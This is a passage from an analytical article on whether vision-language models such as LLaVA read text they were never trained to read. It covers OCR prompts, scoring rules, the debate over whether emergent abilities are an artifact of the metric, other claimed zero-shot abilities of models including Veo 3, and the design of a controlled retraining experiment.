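These differences do not affect the original LLaVA's TextVQA score of 28.9%, because Yuliang Liu and colleagues used the dataset's questions as prompts. They do affect comparisons with its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which scored 58.2%. Without OCR text, the gap between the two models shrinks from about 29 points to 17. The two evaluations also used different scoring rules.

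Kim and Seo (2024), in *On Efficient Language and Vision Assistants for Visually-Situated Natural Language Understanding*, note that models like LLaVA add OCR results to users' queries. They compared ways of using OCR text in training. Supplying it as context raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on text-heavy tests from 47.5% to 48.2%. Training the model to write out the text before answering raised the average to 49.2%, although it did not have to do so during the test. Both gains are small compared with the 12 points LLaVA-1.5 gains from seeing the OCR text at test time.

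OCR text in a prompt can also train a model to read. In *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-style models to predict the user's instruction from the image as well as the answer. They attribute part of the improvement on text tests to instructions that contain "Reference OCR token" lines. Predicting those lines from the image gives the model practice in transcribing text, even though the method was meant to make models pay more attention to images in general.

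A model can get outside help with reading through its design as well as its prompt. *LLaVA-Read* (2024) describes a model that uses an OCR system alongside its image encoders. The table compares its scores with those of PaddleOCR, a dedicated OCR program, on three of OCRBench's word-recognition categories, each scored out of 50.

| System | Regular words | Digit strings | Non-semantic text |
|---|---|---|---|
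| LLaVA-Read with OCR | 48 | 25 | 47 |
| LLaVA-Read without OCR | 46 | 20 | 28 |
| PaddleOCR alone | 40 | 8 | 49 |

Without its OCR system, LLaVA-Read scores two points lower on regular words and 19 points lower on letter strings that form no word. A high score on such strings is usually good evidence that a model reads letters instead of guessing words, but much of LLaVA-Read's score came from the separate OCR system. The test is therefore informative only if the model works from the image alone.

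### A larger copy of the same text

Jiarui Zhang and colleagues show that a model can seem unable to read a word only because the word is small in the picture. They grouped TextVQA questions by how much of the photograph the answer covered, and gave each model the photograph and an enlarged crop around the answer. The table shows percent accuracy for answers covering less than 0.5% of the photograph and for those covering at least 5%.

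| Model | Small text, photograph only | Small text, with crop | Large text, photograph only | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (FlanT5-XL) | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Cropping the photograph raises BLIP-2's accuracy on small text by almost 44 points, with the same weights and the same question. Its low score on whole photographs therefore greatly understates its ability to read, even though none of its tuning data was meant to teach reading.

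The crop makes the letters legible, but it also shows the model which words in the photograph are the answer. That may be why every model in the table does better on small text than on large text once it has the crop. Jiarui Zhang and colleagues argue that finding the text is not the main difficulty, because the models' attention concentrates on the right region even when they answer incorrectly. When the researchers used LLaVA-1.5's own attention and gradients to choose the crop, its score on all of TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 56.1%, so enlargement helps even when no person has marked the answer.

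Image resolution can also change the result. *TestHallVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about multi-page science exams, warns that scores are comparable only at the same resolution. Some models could not fit the full-size pages into their context, so they were also tested on smaller images, which are harder to read.

### Containment, exact match and edit distance

Once the model has answered, someone has to decide whether the answer is right. Exact match requires the whole output to equal the reference answer. Containment scoring, which Yuliang Liu and colleagues used, requires only that the reference occur somewhere in the output. Edit distance counts the characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference. Researchers usually convert it into a similarity,

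similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string.

The average of this similarity over a test is called ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity). Document question-answering tests normally set similarities below 0.5 to zero before averaging. The next table shows how the rules treat five possible outputs for a sign that reads "pharmacy".

| Output | Exact match | Containment | Edit distance | Similarity |
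|---|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | right | right | 0 | 1.00 |
| pharmaey | wrong | wrong | 1 | 0.88 |
| The word in the image is pharmacy | wrong | right | 25 | 0.24 |
| It may be a bakery or a pharmacy | wrong | right | 24 | 0.25 |
| bakery | wrong | wrong | 6 | 0.25 |

The third output is a correct reading in a full sentence, but it fails exact match and gets credit only under containment. Its similarity score is slightly lower than that of the fourth output, which names two possible shops. For this reason, Yuliang Liu and colleagues rejected ANLS for general models, which often add a preamble to their answers. But containment also gives full credit to the two-shop answer and none to "pharmaey", which has seven of the eight letters right.

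Containment scoring can even count a misreading as correct. In their early draft, the group gave examples of models completing strings into familiar words, which they presented as signs of weak perception of letters. LLaVA read "pro" as "proprofs" and "ent" as "entertainment", and mPLUG-Owl read "pacifi" as "pacific ocean". Each output contains the original string, so if that string is the reference, containment scoring marks all three as correct.

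Very short answers are a particular problem because they can turn up by chance. In 200 random letters, a given two-letter string has about a 25% chance of appearing, a three-letter string about 1%, and a four-letter string about 0.04%. Real sentences are not random, so common strings such as "ent" turn up much more often. In the later version of the study, the group dropped questions whose answers had fewer than four symbols. This removes most chance matches and would exclude "pro" and "ent", but not "pacifi".

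Long outputs also gain if they offer several guesses. If each guess is right with probability r, independently of the others, n guesses include the right answer with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each guess has a 10% chance of being right (r = 0.1), the chance that at least one of five guesses is right is 41%. LLaVA's long answers may therefore have raised its score relative to models that reply in a word or two. BLIP-2 recognised more words than LLaVA even though its answers are usually concise, so this bias can't explain BLIP-2's lead and, if anything, would make it look too small.

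TextVQA's standard scorer has the opposite bias. It compares the whole output with answers from ten people and gives roughly

min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

A correct word inside a sentence gets no credit, so the short-answer instruction matters a lot. Each scoring rule favors either models that write sentences or models that write single words.

The 2023 study also mixed these rules when it compared general models with specialised systems. It counted a general model's answer as correct if it contained the right string, but it took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers, which used exact word accuracy for cropped words, ANLS for DocVQA and F1 for form fields. Containment gives the general models an advantage on cropped words, while ANLS gives the specialised system partial credit on documents. The scoring rule could explain a lead of a few points on artistic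 words, but the difference on DocVQA, about 5% against 90%, is much too large for that.

Some newer benchmarks use another language model to mark the answers. *TestHallVQA*, for example, uses Qwen3-30B. Such a judge can accept a correct reading given within a sentence and reject a list of guesses, which none of the string rules does reliably. In transcription, though, it may miss the errors that matter, since it could easily treat "ayreadl" and "already" as the same answer.

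### Sharp jumps from all-or-nothing scores

Exact match and containment both give no credit for a word with one wrong letter, so steady progress in reading letters can look like a sudden gain in reading words. If letter errors are independent, a model that reads a fraction q of letters correctly will read q⁸ of eight-letter words correctly.

| Letters right | Eight-letter words right | Average wrong letters per word |
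|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.8 |
| 98% | 85% | 0.16 |

Letter accuracy rises by 18 points from the first row to the last, while word accuracy rises by 68. The number of wrong letters falls in proportion to the rise in letter accuracy, so a graph of edit distance would show no jump.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, apply this reasoning to emergence with scale. They assume that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law (N/c)^(−a), where a and c are positive constants. The probability of a correct token is then about

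q = exp[−(N/c)^(−a)],

and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is

q^L = exp[−L·(N/c)^(−a)].

For a long answer, the probability of getting every token right stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs quickly, even though the per-token accuracy, q, doesn't change abruptly. The expected number of wrong tokens in an answer of L tokens, L·(1 − q), changes much more gradually.

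A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half its letters right will get 0.4% of eight-letter words right. On 50 such words, the size of one recognition category in OCRBench, it would score zero about 82% of the time, so a test of that size would usually fail to detect its ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 family models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump with size, but the jump largely disappeared when they measured edit distance on the same outputs. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from two metrics. One was exact string match, and the other gave credit only if the right multiple-choice option had the highest probability.

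They then deliberately produced apparent emergence in vision models. They trained small convolutional networks of increasing size to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, and accuracy on single digits improved smoothly. When they counted a success only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They found the same with transformers classifying sequences of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. In a third experiment, networks learned to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell gradually with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed threshold rose abruptly.

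The first two experiments closely resemble scoring OCR by whole words, since one wrong character makes the whole string wrong. They show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced every jump reported in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large models may still have emergent abilities.

One reply is that whole-answer metrics such as exact match often measure what people need. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model that goes from 80% to 98% of digits right becomes useful in practice, even if its digit accuracy improved smoothly. This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

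Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenge the argument more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted performance against a model's pre-training loss instead of its size. On several tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. On multiple-choice knowledge tests, the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures based on the probability the model gave each option. An all-or-nothing metric therefore can't fully explain the threshold on those tests.

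Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation between the two positions. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed, and larger models were steadily more likely to be in the successful group. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had increased gradually. The difference between models that can do the task and those that can't is real in this case, but there is no particular size at which the ability always appears.

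All of this work is about emergence in the scale sense, meaning how performance changes with model size or loss. LLaVA's developers made a claim about training data instead. If LLaVA's letter accuracy improved smoothly with size, that would not show whether CLIP had learned letters from captions. A sharp jump in a model trained on millions of OCR transcripts would also not show whether models can read text without being trained to.

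Metrics also matter to the question of whether models can read without being trained to, because they affect how much reading ability there seems to be to explain. For example, BLIP-2's low whole-word score on scrambled text doesn't show how many letters it got right.

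## Other abilities reported without training

Developers say vision models have shown several other abilities without being trained for them. LLaVA named a person who wasn't in its training data, its successors answered questions in Chinese and about videos, and a video generator solved mazes. The dispute over LLaVA's reading suggests three questions about each case: which stage of training lacked the task, what else could have produced the ability, and what the developers compared the result with.

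These cases show three patterns. A model may inherit knowledge from one of its components, or it may apply an existing skill to a new input or output format. The most ambitious claim is that a model can do a task that nothing in its training appears to have taught.

### Recognising Elon Musk

LLaVA recognised Elon Musk in a headshot and in a meme that shows him as doge, the Shiba Inu from an internet joke. Liu and colleagues write that he "never" appears in the data for either of LLaVA's two training stages. Searching the captions for his name could not confirm this, because the stage 1 captions come from CC3M, whose captions contain no proper nouns. A photograph of Musk in stage 1 would probably have a caption that calls him something like a businessman.

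CLIP is the obvious source of the ability to recognize Musk. OpenAI searched for captions using words from Wikipedia, which surely included "Musk", so CLIP almost certainly trained on photographs of him captioned with his name. Vicuna's training text would have included information about him.

LLaVA still had to connect Musk's face to his name. It does not include CLIP's text encoder, and its projector was apparently never trained on a picture paired with his name. Captions often mention Musk with electric cars and rockets, so CLIP may represent his face as similar to them, and Vicuna may then have supplied the likely name. The headshot is better evidence of recognition than the meme, because Musk's association with the doge joke is well known and a language model might guess his name from the presence of a man in a doge picture.

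In a similar example from LLaVA, the model was shown a still of a couple on a boat at sunset and asked how the film ends. It named Jack and Rose from *Titanic* and described the sinking. LLaVA could have identified the film from the picture, but its knowledge of the plot almost certainly came from Vicuna's text training.

LLaVA's naming of Musk is a clear case of inherited knowledge, although the evidence is two pictures of one very famous man. Liu and colleagues ran no controls, such as testing less famous people or swapping the encoder, so the examples don't show how often LLaVA names people correctly.

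### Answering in Chinese and in new formats

All the image instructions in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data are in English, but the model can answer questions in other languages about images. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding, and on its Chinese translation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

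| Model | Language model size | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7 billion | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7 billion | 60.6 | 56.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 7 billion | 36.0 | 23.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 beat Qwen-VL-Chat in Chinese by 1.6 points when their language models were the same size. Liu and colleagues emphasise the result for the larger LLaVA-1.5, which won by 63.6% to 56.7%. Even the smaller model's result is notable, because only Qwen-VL-Chat had trained on Chinese instructions about images.

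LLaVA-1.5's ability in Chinese must have come from its language model. Its tuning data includes 40,000 text-only conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations in several languages, and Vicuna had already trained on ShareGPT. When Liu and colleagues compared language models, Vicuna 1.3 did significantly worse in Chinese than Vicuna 1.5, which had the same ShareGPT training but was built on LLaMA-2 instead of LLaMA. LLaMA-2-Chat nearly matched Vicuna 1.5 on the English test but fell behind on the Chinese one, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to its mostly English tuning. The model's Chinese therefore depended on both the text its language model was first trained on and the conversations used to tune it.

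This is good evidence that a skill learned from text carried over to questions about images. But the skill does not always carry over. InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, lost a third of its accuracy in Chinese. One possible reason is that the module connecting its encoder to Vicuna also processes the question and may not have learned to handle Chinese. The test is also limited because models answer with the letter of an option, so they have to understand Chinese but not write it. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 still converses poorly in Korean.

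LLaVA-1.5 also followed a format instruction that was not in its image tuning. VizWiz contains questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, some of which nobody could answer from the picture. When Liu and colleagues told the model to reply "Unanswerable" if it lacked the information, its accuracy on those questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. Its image tuning contained only a few format instructions, but Vicuna's developers had already tuned Vicuna to follow written instructions. The gain on unanswerable questions alone does not show that the model can tell which questions are unanswerable, because a model that always replied "Unanswerable" would score 100% on them.

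### From images to video

LLaVA-NeXT was trained only on images, yet its developers found it surprisingly good at answering questions about videos. A later model card, LMMs-Lab's *LLaVA NeXT Video 32B Qwen*, attributes this to AnyRes, which cuts a large image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and gives the language model all the resulting vectors as one sequence. For a video, frames take the place of tiles, so the model receives a familiar kind of input and can describe each frame as it would an image.

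This explains how the model can recognise what is in a video, but not how it could follow events. The tiles of an image all show the same moment, so a model cannot learn from them that one picture comes after another.

Many video tests don't require a model to know the order of the frames. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 42.7% of the video questions in SEED-Bench correctly from the middle frame alone, where guessing among four options gives 25%. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) examined seven widely used tests and found that in five of them, models could answer more than 30% of the questions about equally well with the frames in random order.

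*Video-Index* (2026), an audit from October, found the same problem on a larger scale. Across 51 benchmarks, models kept a median 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they saw only a tenth of the video. Guessing explains some of the remaining accuracy, but it cannot account for 96%. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its accuracy by answering at random.

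When video frames were shuffled, models scored near chance on two tests that depend on frame order. *Lost in Time* (2024) compares one of these tests, the new TVBench, with MVBench, a popular video test. On shuffled videos, the video model Tarsier-34B scored only 4.7 points above chance on TVBench, compared with 33.9 points above chance on MVBench. On the other test, described in *TimeBlind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 49.6% with shuffled frames, which is about chance.

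A model can also ignore the order of video frames when that order would help. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames of face videos made little difference to vision-language models. It made more difference to classifiers that use only the video, so the order evidently contained useful information.

*ViTAL-X* (2026) tests whether models, including LLaVA-NeXT, can tell a video from an altered version, such as one played backwards or with its events reordered. Existing models such as VideoPrism and PE scored only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and LLaVA-NeXT did substantially worse than the paper's own model. That model had trained on similar alterations, so its lead is unsurprising. The paper concludes that scaling up language and vision models alone does not produce an understanding of time. The results fit this conclusion,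 but a test of a few models can't establish it.

There is therefore good evidence that LLaVA-NeXT applies its image recognition to video frames, but only weak evidence that it gained an understanding of time. *LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave* (2024), which presents a later model, describes such transfers more cautiously. It lists writing a Twitter post about a video as an "emerging" capability, but suggests that the model is probably combining two tasks it was trained on, writing posts about several images and answering questions about videos.

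### Localising objects without location labels

When LLaVA-1.5 writes "cat", its attention tends to fall on the cat. Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, used this to find objects in images. For each output token i, they averaged the attention to every square of the image over all layers and heads, which gives a map Aᵢ. Some background squares attract attention whatever the model is writing, so they subtracted the average map for the whole answer of r tokens:

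Aᵢ − (1/r) Σⱼ Aⱼ.

They then gave the point with the highest value to SAM, a separate model that outlines the object at a given point.

On COCO photographs, 34.0% of the points taken from LLaVA-1.5's attention maps landed on an object of the right category, compared with 10.5% of random points. SAM was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the attention maps.

Cao and colleagues also tested the models on full descriptions in which each phrase has to match an outlined object. LLaVA-1.5 with SAM recalled 42.7% of the objects, slightly more than GLaMM (40.8%), a model trained on outlines. But this measure also depends on the wording, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote better captions. GLaMM's outlines were more accurate, overlapping the correct ones by 65.6% on average, compared with 59.3% for LLaVA-1.5 with SAM.

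The phrase "without grounding supervision" is misleading, because LLaVA-1.5 trained on location labels. Its tuning data includes 48,000 samples from RefCOCO and 86,000 from Visual Genome, together a fifth of the total. Each sample either gives the model a region to describe or asks it for "the bounding box coordinate of the region this sentence describes". Cao and colleagues used the same data to train their own model. Their claim holds for outlines, which LLaVA-1.5 never learned to draw, but not for locations in general.

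The attention maps might have worked without those labels. To write "cat", a model needs information from the squares that show the cat, so training on captions alone could teach it to attend to them. Liu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 before adding the location data, and applying the attention method to that version would show how much the labels contributed.

*PixFoundation* (2025) retested the idea and again found that LLaVA-1.5's attention could locate objects better than some models trained to outline them. However, it used an "oracle" to choose the best result, which shows what the attention maps contain but not what a user could get without already knowing the answer. It also has the same problem with location labels, because it used LLaVA-1.5. The evidence best supports the interpretation that LLaVA-1.5 had already learned to locate objects and that Cao and colleagues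 found a new way to extract the locations.

### Video generators that solve vision tasks

The broadest claim is about Veo 3, a Google model that generates a video from a starting image and a written instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) report that it can do many tasks "it was neither trained nor adapted for". They examined 18,384 videos across 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured. In one task, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along a maze's path to a green circle, and a program checked whether the red circle crossed a wall. The table shows some results for the best of ten attempts.

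| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Marking edges | 0.77 | 0.90, specialised system |
| Separating large objects (overlap with correct outlines) | 0.74 | 0.73, the image editor Nano Banana |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | near chance, Veo 2 |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14%, Veo 2 |

If a model has a 14% chance of solving a maze on one attempt, ten independent attempts would raise its chance of solving it at least once to about 78%. For edges and outlines, Wiedemer and colleagues also used the best frame of each video. Picking that frame requires comparing the frames with the right answer, so they report last-frame results and describe the best frame as a ceiling.

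The service that runs Veo also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this model probably solved some tasks, such as a Sudoku, before Veo generated any video. As a control, they gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task, so Veo probably contributed to those results.

The paper has no comparable control for the training data, which it describes only as web-scale. Videos of people solving mazes, tracing outlines and cutting objects out of their backgrounds are common online. Veo 3 separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background (0.74) than a white one (0.66). Wiedemer and colleagues suggest this may be because green screens are widely used. If so, Veo 3 learned part of the task from ordinary footage, much as CLIP could learn to read from captions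 that repeat the words on a sign.

Of these cases, maze solving comes closest to having no evident source in the training data. But Google has not released that data, so outsiders' inability to see a source is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

The ability proved less dependable in later tests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, with six videos per prompt. They found that it could follow short, simple paths but failed on long ones with many branches, and they call such models "not yet reliable" as reasoners. Wiedemer and colleagues had also found that Veo 3 scored below the 33% expected by chance on puzzles that require rotating or reflecting a shape.

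Videos can look good despite such failures. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the video generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality but reached the right result in only 1.6% of cases. More attempts may not solve the problem. Wiedemer and colleagues saw no plateau within ten attempts, but *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) reports that the gains from repeated sampling level off on hard mazes.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer video generators on 27 tasks in August. The best, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video keeps to the rules, so it is not the share of tasks solved. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one generator solved and at least one failed in a trial, so the scores partly reflect the chosen difficulty. Describing the full solution in the prompt improved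 scores only a little, so the models often fail at carrying out a plan as well as at finding one.

The same study shows how training on some tasks affects others. He and colleagues compared three generators with versions that other researchers had tuned on a million artificial examples of visual reasoning. They grouped their own tasks by how closely their structure matched that of those examples.

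| Generator | Similar tasks | Partly similar tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

For all three generators, the gain shrank as the tasks became less similar to the training examples, and Wan2.1 got worse on the least similar ones. If the original training on web video works the same way, Veo 3 is more likely to succeed on tasks that resemble something in its data. But the pattern did not hold for every task, and tuning on a million artificial examples may transfer less widely than training on a much larger and more varied collection.

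A small amount of training can also reveal what a generator has already learned. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of the image generator Nano Banana Pro lightly tuned on vision tasks. It beat SAM 3, a specialised system, on several tests of outlining objects. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the generator already had the necessary representations and that tuning mainly taught it the output format. That is plausible, and similar to how training on LLaVAR's text data extracted more letter information from a frozen encoder. But Vision Banana was trained on these tasks, so its scores are not zero-shot, and they do not show how the generator acquired those representations.

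## Designing a test that separates the explanations

Most experiments on how these models read control for one rival explanation at a time. A single study could control for guessing, leaked data, lenient scoring and learning from captions together. The original LLaVA would suit such a study because it takes little compute to retrain and its own training data is public.

### Writing the claim down

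"This model reads text it was never trained to read" combines two claims, that the model can read text and that it wasn't trained to. Testing the finished model can refute only the first, because a model that learned to read from captions could score the same as one that didn't. The group therefore states the claims separately and decides in advance what would refute each.

- Ability: after its two training stages, LLaVA can transcribe strings of five to seven random letters in clear type. The claim fails if it gets fewer than half the letters right.
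- Origin: LLaVA would have this ability even if no caption in CLIP's training data had repeated words from its picture. The claim fails if removing such captions costs the model more than half of its score above chance.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they aren't arbitrary. A model that gets half the letters right would get only 1.6% of six-letter strings completely right (0.5⁶), and few people would say that a model that does worse than that can read.

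### New strings and new photographs

The group makes 300 strings of each type in the table, all five to seven letters long. *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) defines a pseudoword as a meaningless string that follows the letter patterns of a language.

| Type | Example | What could help besides the printed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | market | familiar appearance, spelling and meaning |
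| Rare word | gimlet | spelling and meaning |
| Near miss | morket | nothing; the familiar word is a wrong answer |
| Pseudoword | snarbel | common letter patterns |
| Random letters | xkpmwq | nothing |

The test needs near misses, which are slightly altered words, because random letters alone can hide guessing. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word 4.9% of the time when they had shuffled the word's inner letters and 6.0% of the time when they had swapped in similar-looking letters. It never did so for random letters, which don't resemble any particular word.

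Short strings matter for the same reason. The model restored 8% to 10% of shuffled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the longer ones. Each length group had only 52 to 86 words, so the exact cut-off is uncertain.

Another 600 words help separate guessing from learning through captions. Half, such as "unisex", are common on signs and labels but not in running text. The other half, such as "whereas", are common in running text but seldom appear in pictures. The group can choose them by comparing word counts from LAION's pictures and captions with counts from a large collection of ordinary text. LLaVA should do better on the first half if captions taught CLIP to read, and on the second if its language model is guessing.

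Each string appears in 12 versions, which combine three letter heights (8, 15 and 30 pixels), two fonts, and sharp or blurred lettering. The five main types of string give 18,000 images. Every string gets the same 12 settings, much as Gjølbye and colleagues kept the typography the same for all words on a given background, so a difference between word types can't come from the font. The largest letters must still fit in the picture. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on colour names printed in coloured ink and found that it tended to choose the ink colour instead of the word when the text overflowed the image or had low contrast.

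The group also takes 300 photographs, because rendered strings don't test whether a model can find text in a scene. It prints pseudowords on signs and packaging, because even new photographs can show names that recur in web captions. It then places these objects in real scenes and photographs each scene twice, once with the text covered.

### Controls

The no-image control replaces each rendered string with a blank picture. For the photographs, covering the text is a better control because it keeps every other clue to the answer.

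The wrong-image control requires no extra runs for the rendered strings. Every string comes with the same prompts, so the group can score each output against the answer to a different image. The average of these scores is the floor, the score a model gets from chance matches and lenient marking.

Supervised OCR systems show whether the images are legible. In addition to the single-word test, Lee and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters on whole pages and had 15 systems transcribe them. On the English pages, the word error rates of two traditional systems, Tesseract and docTR, rose by at most 0.72 percentage points. The rates of general-purpose models rose by as much as 6.9 points, though Gemini 3 Flash's never rose by more than 0.23. If a traditional system gets fewer than 95% of the letters right in one of the 12 settings, the group excludes that setting from the main result.

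Human readers show how much people normally correct odd spellings. In their test with overlapping words, Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the items for their ten readers and included attention checks. The same arrangement would work here, with each person transcribing a few hundred images from all five types. The group also gives Vicuna the strings as typed text to copy, which separates trouble writing unusual strings from trouble seeing them.

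### Prompts and scoring

The group writes five prompts before running the model and reports the average, lowest and highest scores, because the choice of prompt can change how models rank. On the altered Chinese idioms that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-5 got its best score when told that the picture showed an idiom (5.0%, against 0.0% with the basic prompt). Claude Opus 4.1 got its worst score, 0.0%, when told this, and reached 5.2% with another prompt. Each gap is about five idioms out of 100, so some of it may be chance.

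*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompts as a sample from a larger set, to estimate how much performance varies across them. Five prompts are a very small sample for this, but much better than one.

The main score is the edit-distance similarity between the output and the printed string. The prompts ask for the answer in quotation marks. If the marks are missing, the scoring program removes a fixed list of opening phrases, such as "The word in the image is", and scores the rest. An output with several quoted guesses gets zero. The group also reports exact match and containment so others can compare the results with older studies.

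Refusals and endless repetitions also score zero. Lee and colleagues instead excluded any page that a model had failed to process in one of the conditions. This makes the conditions comparable, but it can overstate the accuracy of a model that often fails. For example, Gemma4-E2B's Chinese result covers only 255 of the 500 pages.

For near misses, the type of error matters as much as the score. Lee and colleagues separated errors that restored the original word from small misreadings and unrelated output. On shuffled English words, 59% of olmOCR-2's errors restored the original, compared with none of Tesseract's. But olmOCR-2 made errors on only 4.8% of these words, so it restored the original for about 3% of them overall.

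### How many items

For answers scored right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% margin as

1.96 · √[p(1 − p) / n],

where p is the accuracy and n the number of independent items. The table shows the margin at 85% accuracy.

| Items | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 |
| 100 | ±7.0 |
| 300 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 |
| 3,000 | ±1.3 |

The difference between scores on two word types is less precise than either score alone. With 300 strings of each type and scores of 85% and 75%, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is ±6.4 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that a two-point gap between models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

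The formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a margin of zero when a model gets every item wrong, and a model could easily do so on random letters scored by exact match. Bowyer et al. recommend alternatives including the Wilson interval, which puts the true accuracy between 0% and 1.3% when a model gets none of 300 items right. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval was among the best methods for right-or-wrong scores.

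The 12 versions of a string are not 12 independent items, since a model that misreads one version will probably misread others. If results for versions of the same string have a correlation of r, the margin grows by a factor of

√[1 + (12 − 1)·r].

With r = 0.3, the margin roughly doubles, and the 3,600 images of each word type give about as much information as 840 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The simplest solution is to average the 12 scores for each string and treat the 300 averages as the data.

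The group can recover some precision by making each near miss from one of the common words and analysing the difference within each pair. If the scores in a pair have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### Retraining without text

All the tests so far measure what LLaVA can do. To learn where the ability came from, the group has to change the training data and see whether the ability disappears.

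A research group could retrain LLaVA after removing every sample whose answer repeats words that an OCR program finds in the picture. For comparison, it would train another version with the same number of samples removed at random. LLaVA's two training stages together take about 110 processor-hours, so three runs of each version, with different random starting points, would take under 700. This would test only whether LLaVA's own training taught it to read.

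Retraining CLIP takes far more computing power. Radford and colleagues reported that training their largest vision transformer, the type LLaVA uses, took 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. Park and colleagues ruled out similar experiments on pre-training as "computationally prohibitive" and changed only the tuning data. A group retraining CLIP also has to use public data in place of OpenAI's.

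| Model | Public training data | What the group can change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | both of its own stages | captions and tuning samples that repeat visible text |
| LLaVA-1.5 | both of its own stages | the same, plus OCR-VQA and other reading tasks |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-2B image links and captions | pictures with text, or the captions that repeat it |
| Text-free CLIP from Lin and colleagues | 107 million LAION pairs | text pictures, which the group can add back |

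Lin and colleagues trained encoders on 3 million and 12 million pairs with eight A100 processors, which a university group can afford. The new study would train three encoders on equal numbers of LAION pairs. The first would get a random selection, and the second would get only pictures without text. The third would get the same pictures as the first, but with every word that appears in a picture deleted from its caption. Because this shortens the captions, the researchers would delete the same number of other words from the first encoder's captions.

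The group then builds a LLaVA on each encoder, with no reading tasks in the tuning data. If the third version reads as well as the first, pictures of writing were enough to produce the ability. If it does no better than the second, the ability depended on captions that repeat the text. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison with BLIP, but they tuned every model on question answering before testing it.

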